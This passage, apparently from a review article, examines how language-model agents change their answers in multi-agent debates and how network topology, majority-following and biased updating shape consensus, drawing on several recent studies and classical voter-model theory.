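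The Qwen figure is misleading. In four of the six Qwen models, most responses stopped before giving a final answer, apparently because they hit a length limit, and the software took the last option letter in the text as the answer. When Li and colleagues reran those models with extended reasoning switched off, the models' loss rates fell from 22–48% to 2–6%, which lowers the family average to about 4%.

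The reruns also removed the apparent benefit of a more selective safeguard, which returned the initial answer only if the majority changed in the first round. Before the reruns, it had prevented 74 losses but blocked 56 repairs. After them, it prevented 16 losses and blocked 17 repairs.

The remaining differences depend on whether agents tend to move towards right answers or away from them, not on how often they change their answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B revised their answers at nearly the same rate during debate, yet Llama lost right majorities about four times as often. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, likewise found that the models' own reasoning ability and the diversity of the group most affected success in logic-puzzle debates. Changing the order of discussion or showing agents one another's confidence made little difference.

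Extended reasoning makes debates less likely to lose a right majority or repair a wrong one, but both still happen. When Li and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-20b from low to medium, the share of right majorities lost fell from 3.1% to 2.2%, and the share of wrong majorities repaired fell from 16.0% to 12.2%. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, another reasoning model, lost 18% of its right majorities and repaired 12% of its wrong ones. These runs counted a tie as a wrong decision, which raises the number of losses.

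Agents may also correct errors by thinking again. Li and colleagues tested this by running debate and private revision from the same first answers. In private revision, each agent saw only its own previous response. Across twelve combinations of model and benchmark, private revision was 1.4 to 4.8 percentage points less accurate than debate when ties counted as wrong. When ties that included the right answer received partial credit, private revision ranged from 1.6 points less accurate than debate to 0.4 points more accurate.

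Much of debate's apparent advantage therefore came from turning ties into decisions. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports one comparison in which private revision reached 65.3% accuracy and debate among copies of one model reached 62.0%. Some agents that correct their answers in a debate would have done so alone, so not every correction is evidence that right answers spread better than wrong ones.

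In the twelve comparisons, Li and colleagues ran six debates from each set of saved first answers. Repeated runs are needed to separate luck from persuasion because they can show whether the same answer keeps winning after a 2–1 split or the winner changes from run to run, as random copying predicts.

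## Whether the interaction graph matters

In most of the debates so far, every agent read every other agent's answers. In the voter model, the graph of who reads whom determines how quickly a group agrees and how much each agent's first answer counts, with better-connected agents' answers counting for more. These two effects need separate tests, because a graph could change the speed of agreement without changing which answer wins.

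### Measuring how confidence spreads

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, argued that the graph has almost no effect on the final state of groups of language models. The study measured each agent's confidence in a claim, from 0 to 1, rather than its choice of answer. The classical theory for such numbers is averaging, in which each agent's confidence moves part of the way towards its neighbours' confidence.

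Averaging is closely related to the voter model. If an agent moves its confidence in an answer halfway towards a random neighbour's, its expected confidence changes exactly as its chance of giving that answer would if it copied the neighbour half the time. The same degree weights therefore determine the average outcome in both models. But agents that average end up with the same degree of belief, rather than unanimous on one of the two answers as they would be if they copied.

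Dhayalkar asked each agent for its confidence in a claim as a two-digit percentage, then averaged all possible replies, weighted by the probability the model gave each, to avoid sampling noise. Each prompt presented the agent as having already stated one of seven confidence levels, then showed it a peer's confidence, also at one of seven levels, in one of four wordings. The 45 claims were 15 true ones, 15 common myths and 15 unsettled questions. Including controls in which agents reconsidered without hearing from a peer, there were 73,080 measurements across eight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters.

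If agents averaged their own confidence with a peer's, every update would land between the two values, but 22–68% of updates, depending on the model, landed outside that range. Many of these moved in the direction the model drifted without a peer, but 4–38% of updates left the range against that drift. When agent and peer disagreed by at least 0.30, 5–24% of updates moved away from the peer. In the voter model, a node can copy a neighbour, but the neighbour can never push it towards the opposite opinion.

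Dhayalkar then ran 640 groups of 12 real agents for eight rounds on four kinds of graph: complete graphs, rings, stars and small-world networks, which are rings with some links redirected as shortcuts. Two of the four claims were false: that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and that humans use only 10% of their brains. On these false claims, changing the graph shifted a model's final confidence by at most 0.11, while final confidence differed between models by up to 0.82.

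The next table compares the average change in a pair's confidence during one exchange with what whole groups came to believe.

| Model | Change on true claims | Change on false claims | Groups believed the false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | +0.229 | +0.248 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | +0.100 | +0.096 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 3B | +0.003 | −0.070 | No |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.069 | −0.025 | Yes |
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.102 | −0.015 | Yes |
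| Gemma 2 9B | +0.107 | −0.040 | No |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.187 | −0.088 | No |
| Mistral 7B | +0.050 | −0.084 | No |

Model size was a poor predictor of whether groups accepted the false claims, since groups of the 7B Qwen model did and groups of the 3B model did not. The 3B model's real groups also ended below 0.5 on the true claim, so it was no better at telling true claims from false ones. Mistral's real groups narrowly rejected the false claims, ending at 0.47, while Llama's ended at 0.14.

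Dhayalkar suggests testing pairs of agents on known falsehoods before using a model in a group. The average from such a test can mislead, as the table shows. In pairs, Qwen 7B and Gemma 3 4B became slightly less confident in false claims on average, but their real groups finished at 0.73 and 0.79. The average gives equal weight to all 49 combinations of starting confidence, but a group may spend most of its time in a few of them. The average also covers 15 myths, and the groups discussed only two of them.

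### Speed, destination and starting beliefs

To study larger groups, Dhayalkar fitted an update rule to the measurements and used it to simulate 10,000 agents for 30 rounds on 27 graphs. The analysis used each graph's algebraic connectivity, a number that is zero when the graph is in separate pieces and tends to grow as the graph becomes harder to split. Connectivity and the average number of neighbours together explained none of the variation in final average confidence beyond what other factors explained. Dhayalkar concluded that a designer choosing between graphs "is adjusting a variable that hardly matters".

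This result is weak evidence against the classical theory. As Dhayalkar acknowledges, in that theory connectivity predicts how fast a group converges, not where it ends up. If agents' starting beliefs are unrelated to their positions in the graph, the weighted average of those beliefs is nearly the same on every large graph, so neutral averaging would also produce nearly the same final belief. A test of the claim about speed would compare how quickly beliefs converge on different graphs.

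The weak influence of starting beliefs is stronger evidence that the graph matters little. If agents averaged their beliefs, a group that started 0.1 more confident should finish about 0.1 more confident. But simulated groups of the two smallest Qwen models ended at the same average confidence whether they started at 0.3 or 0.7. For four other models, an extra 0.1 at the start added only 0.02 to 0.05 at the end. If first answers barely affect the outcome, the weights the graph gives them can't matter much.

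Stubborn agents also had less influence than averaging predicts. In some simulations, up to 10% of agents always reported a confidence of 0.95, which moved the final average by at most 0.15. If the other agents had instead started at 0.5 and moved halfway towards one random peer in each round, the group's average would, by calculation, have reached about 0.86 after 30 rounds. In Dhayalkar's simulations, the stubborn agents mainly kept groups from agreeing. With the 3B Qwen model, the share of runs that reached agreement fell from 91% to 17%.

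The simulations' accuracy depends on how well the fitted rule describes real agents. Averaging made errors 1.3 to 4.1 times as large as the rule's when predicting the agents' next step. But small errors can accumulate over 30 rounds, and the rule does not account for earlier exchanges. The language models are also small by current standards.

Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, found similar behaviour in one larger model. Three agents diagnosed diseases from lists of symptoms, arranged in a one-way ring so that each read one other agent. The researchers compared averaging with a rule that also pulls each agent towards a hidden "anchor", a fixed belief of its own that may differ from its first answer. They fitted both rules to some runs and used them to predict others.

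For Llama 3.1 70B, the anchor rule explained 44% of the variation in round-to-round changes, compared with 5% for averaging. Its agents could become more confident in the right diagnosis than any of them had been at the start. Averaging predicted better for gpt-oss-20b, and the two rules performed about equally well for Qwen3-32B. Each model had only 30 runs, covering ten diseases, but the results suggest that neither averaging nor a strong pull toward an anchor describes every model.

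### Why a pull can make the graph irrelevant

A bias towards one answer can lead agents to agree on it on any graph, even if they otherwise copy their neighbours at random. In *Biased Opinion Dynamics*, Anagnostopoulos, Becchetti and colleagues (2020) studied a group in which everyone starts with the less favoured of two answers. At each update, a randomly chosen agent adopts the favoured answer with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise copies a random neighbour. They proved that, on any graph, all $n$ agents almost certainly hold the favoured answer within a number of rounds proportional to $(\log n)/\alpha$.

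Tracing answers back to their source, as in the calculation of consensus times, shows why. A trace now stops if it reaches an outright adoption, in which case the answer is the favoured one. Whichever agent the trace is at, it reaches one update per round on average, and each update is an outright adoption with probability $\alpha$. The probability that the trace has reached no outright adoption after $t$ rounds is therefore about $e^{-\alpha t}$. The graph affects which agents the trace passes through, but not this probability.

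An agent's current answer depends on the group's first answers only if its trace reaches the start. With $\alpha=0.1$, this happens 82% of the time after two rounds but only 5% after 30. The graph's weights could therefore matter a great deal in a typical short debate but hardly at all in simulations as long as Dhayalkar's.

The anchor rule leads to a similar conclusion when all agents have the same anchor. Once they all reach it, neither the anchor nor their neighbours pull them away, so the group can settle there on any graph. Copies of one model may well share an anchor, and each of Dhayalkar's groups consisted of copies of a single model.

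The graph matters again when anchors differ. Suppose each of ten agents settles halfway between its own anchor and its neighbours' average belief. One agent's anchor is 100% confidence in a wrong answer, and the other nine agents' anchors are 0%. On a complete graph, those nine end up with 5% confidence in the wrong answer. On a star, they end up with 33% if the wrong agent is at the centre. If it is at the edge, the other outer agents end up with about 2%. Dhayalkar's conclusion may therefore not extend to groups that mix models with different beliefs.

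### Following the majority on a dense graph

The picture changes when agents follow the majority of their neighbours. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues kept the same pull but replaced random copying with this rule, breaking ties at random. If $\alpha$ is at most $(1-\varepsilon)/2$ for some positive $\varepsilon$, and every agent has at least $\Delta$ neighbours, the average number of single updates before everyone holds the favoured answer is at least

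$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon^2\Delta/6}}{6n}.$$

In large, dense networks, this waiting time grows exponentially with the number of neighbours. The bound is of little use for small groups, but we can calculate exactly their waiting times on a complete graph. The table gives the average number of rounds until everyone holds the favoured answer when $\alpha=0.1$.

| Agents | Copying, complete graph | Majority rule, complete graph | Either rule, ring |
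|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 24 | At most 26 |
| 11 | 16 | 307 | At most 34 |
| 21 | 20 | About 34,000 | At most 40 |

The two rules are identical on a ring because each agent has only two neighbours. If the neighbours agree, the agent adopts their answer under both rules, and if they disagree, it picks one of their answers at random. On a complete graph, agents that follow the majority escape only when about half the group happens to hold the favoured answer at once.

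If the favoured answer is right, the table shows how long a group takes to escape a wrong consensus. For agents that follow the majority, recovery is much slower when every agent reads every other agent than when they are arranged in a ring. But if the favoured answer is wrong, a ring makes it easier for that answer to replace a correct consensus. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues proved that having few neighbours guarantees a quick change on rings and some other families of graphs, but they doubt that this holds in general.

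Majority-following creates a tipping point, as the S-shaped response curves do. Mukhopadhyay, Mazumdar and Roy (2020), in *Voter and Majority Dynamics with Biased and Stubborn Agents*, analysed complete graphs on which agents holding the less favoured answer reconsider more often. If they reconsider twice as often and the favoured answer starts with 20% support, then under random copying the favoured answer wins 75% of the time among ten agents and 99.9% among 50. If each agent instead follows the majority among itself and two random peers, the favoured answer must start with more than a third of a large group to have a good chance of winning.

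### A hundred agents on ten networks

*When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2025) describes an experiment in which the outcome depended on the graph. It placed 100 Gemini 1.5 Flash agents on ten networks. In nine of them each agent had about 19 neighbours, and in the tenth every agent was connected to every other. Each agent answered yes or no to whether it felt positive about green energy because of its financial benefits. It saw its previous answer and the percentage of its neighbours who disagreed with it.

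When 80% of agents started with "no", every network reached consensus in all ten runs, usually within four or five rounds. When 80% started with "yes", the results depended heavily on the network. A lattice, where agents are linked to those nearest them, reached consensus in every run, after 4.8 rounds on average. The complete graph and a network of tight clusters never did within the 25-round limit. Two networks connected through a few bridging agents reached consensus in 40% and 50% of runs.

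The voter model, in which agents copy each other at random, predicts almost the opposite. Starting from an 80–20 split, 100 agents on a complete graph would take about 50 rounds on average to agree, and they would take longer on a lattice.

The agents' response curves suggest an explanation. In separate tests of this type of question, agents switched from "yes" to "no" at least half the time once about 55% of their peers disagreed, but switched from "no" to "yes" that often only once about 95% did. When 20% of agents answer "yes", each of them sees about 80% of its peers disagree on any graph, so it is likely to switch at its first update. The calculated average time for 20 such agents to each update at least once is 3.6 rounds, slightly less than the observed time.

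An agent that answers "no" rarely switches when 80% of the agents it sees disagree. On a complete graph, every "no" agent sees nearly that percentage, so almost none switch. If each agent sees only 19 neighbours, about 8% of "no" agents would by chance have at most one neighbour who agrees with them. These agents can switch, and their "no" neighbours then see more disagreement. The switching can spread across a lattice, but in a network of tight clusters it can stop at a cluster's edge.

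If this explanation is right, the graph matters most when the group as a whole is close to a threshold that some neighbourhoods cross by chance. The difference between zero successes in ten runs and ten successes in ten is too large to be luck, but it comes from one model and one question without a right answer.

### Fewer neighbours in ordinary debates

The graph had a smaller effect in a study of written discussion. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026), groups of 25 agents with assigned personas discussed four political topics for ten rounds. In a control, the same agents continued alone, reading only their own earlier text.

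| Arrangement | Other agents read, on average | Fall in opinion variance | Runs ending on one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0 | 44% | Not applicable |
| Small-world network | 6 | 70% | 12 of 36 |
| Two-block network | 6–7 | 82% | 20 of 36 |
| Complete graph | 24 | 86% | 21 of 36 |

About half of the fall in diversity on the complete graph also happened without any communication, so no choice of graph could have prevented it. As expected, the most connected groups lost the most diversity. But only the difference between the complete graph and the small-world network was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when Fadel and colleagues used the agents' own stated positions instead of positions a separate model inferred from their text.

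The number of neighbours also can't explain the whole pattern. The two-block network had almost as few links as the small-world network, yet its results were closer to those of the complete graph. About four fifths of its expected links were inside the blocks, but the blocks' final positions differed by more than chance in only one of 36 runs, after correcting for the number of tests.

Fewer neighbours also weakened biased consensus in Okawa's debates over meaningless symbols. Okawa predicted this with a model in which influence adds up over the peers an agent sees, so eight peers against two have a stronger effect than four against one. The response curve of De Marzo and colleagues depends only on the share of peers on each side, so both splits would have the same effect.

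How much a sparse graph should help depends on whether the influence of each peer adds up or only the share of peers holding each answer matters. Suppose an agent that sees ten peers split 6–4 follows the majority 69% of the time. If influence adds up, an agent that sees five peers split 3–2 would follow the majority only 60% of the time. If only the share matters, the figure stays at 69%, and a sparser graph changes the outcome only because neighbourhoods differ by chance. Showing both splits to individual agents would test which explanation is right without running a debate.

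### A wrong agent at the hub

The most direct test of the degree weights is to move a wrong agent from the edge of a network to its centre and change nothing else. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert placed their minorities at random, so their results don't isolate the effect of position. Dhayalkar's groups included star networks, but comparing average outcomes between graphs can hide a strong effect of which agent is at the centre.

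In a group of 12 agents that take turns, the calculated probability that a single wrong agent converts everyone is as follows.

| Position of the wrong agent | Random copying | Following the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of a star | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Edge of a star | 1/22 | 0 |
| Complete graph | 1/12 | 0 |

The central agent is powerful under both rules because the outer agents can read only its answer. Majority-following protects the group completely when the error starts in either of the other two positions, but it doesn't help when the error starts at the centre. The wrong answer then wins if six of the 11 outer agents adopt it before the central agent first updates, which happens half the time.

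An experiment should record the answers after every round, since a pull towards the right answer could erase a large early effect. With $\alpha=0.1$, an agent's answer would trace back to some agent's first answer 74% of the time after three rounds, but only 37% of the time after ten. A wrong agent at the hub could therefore mislead the others in a short debate, even if they would recover in a longer one.
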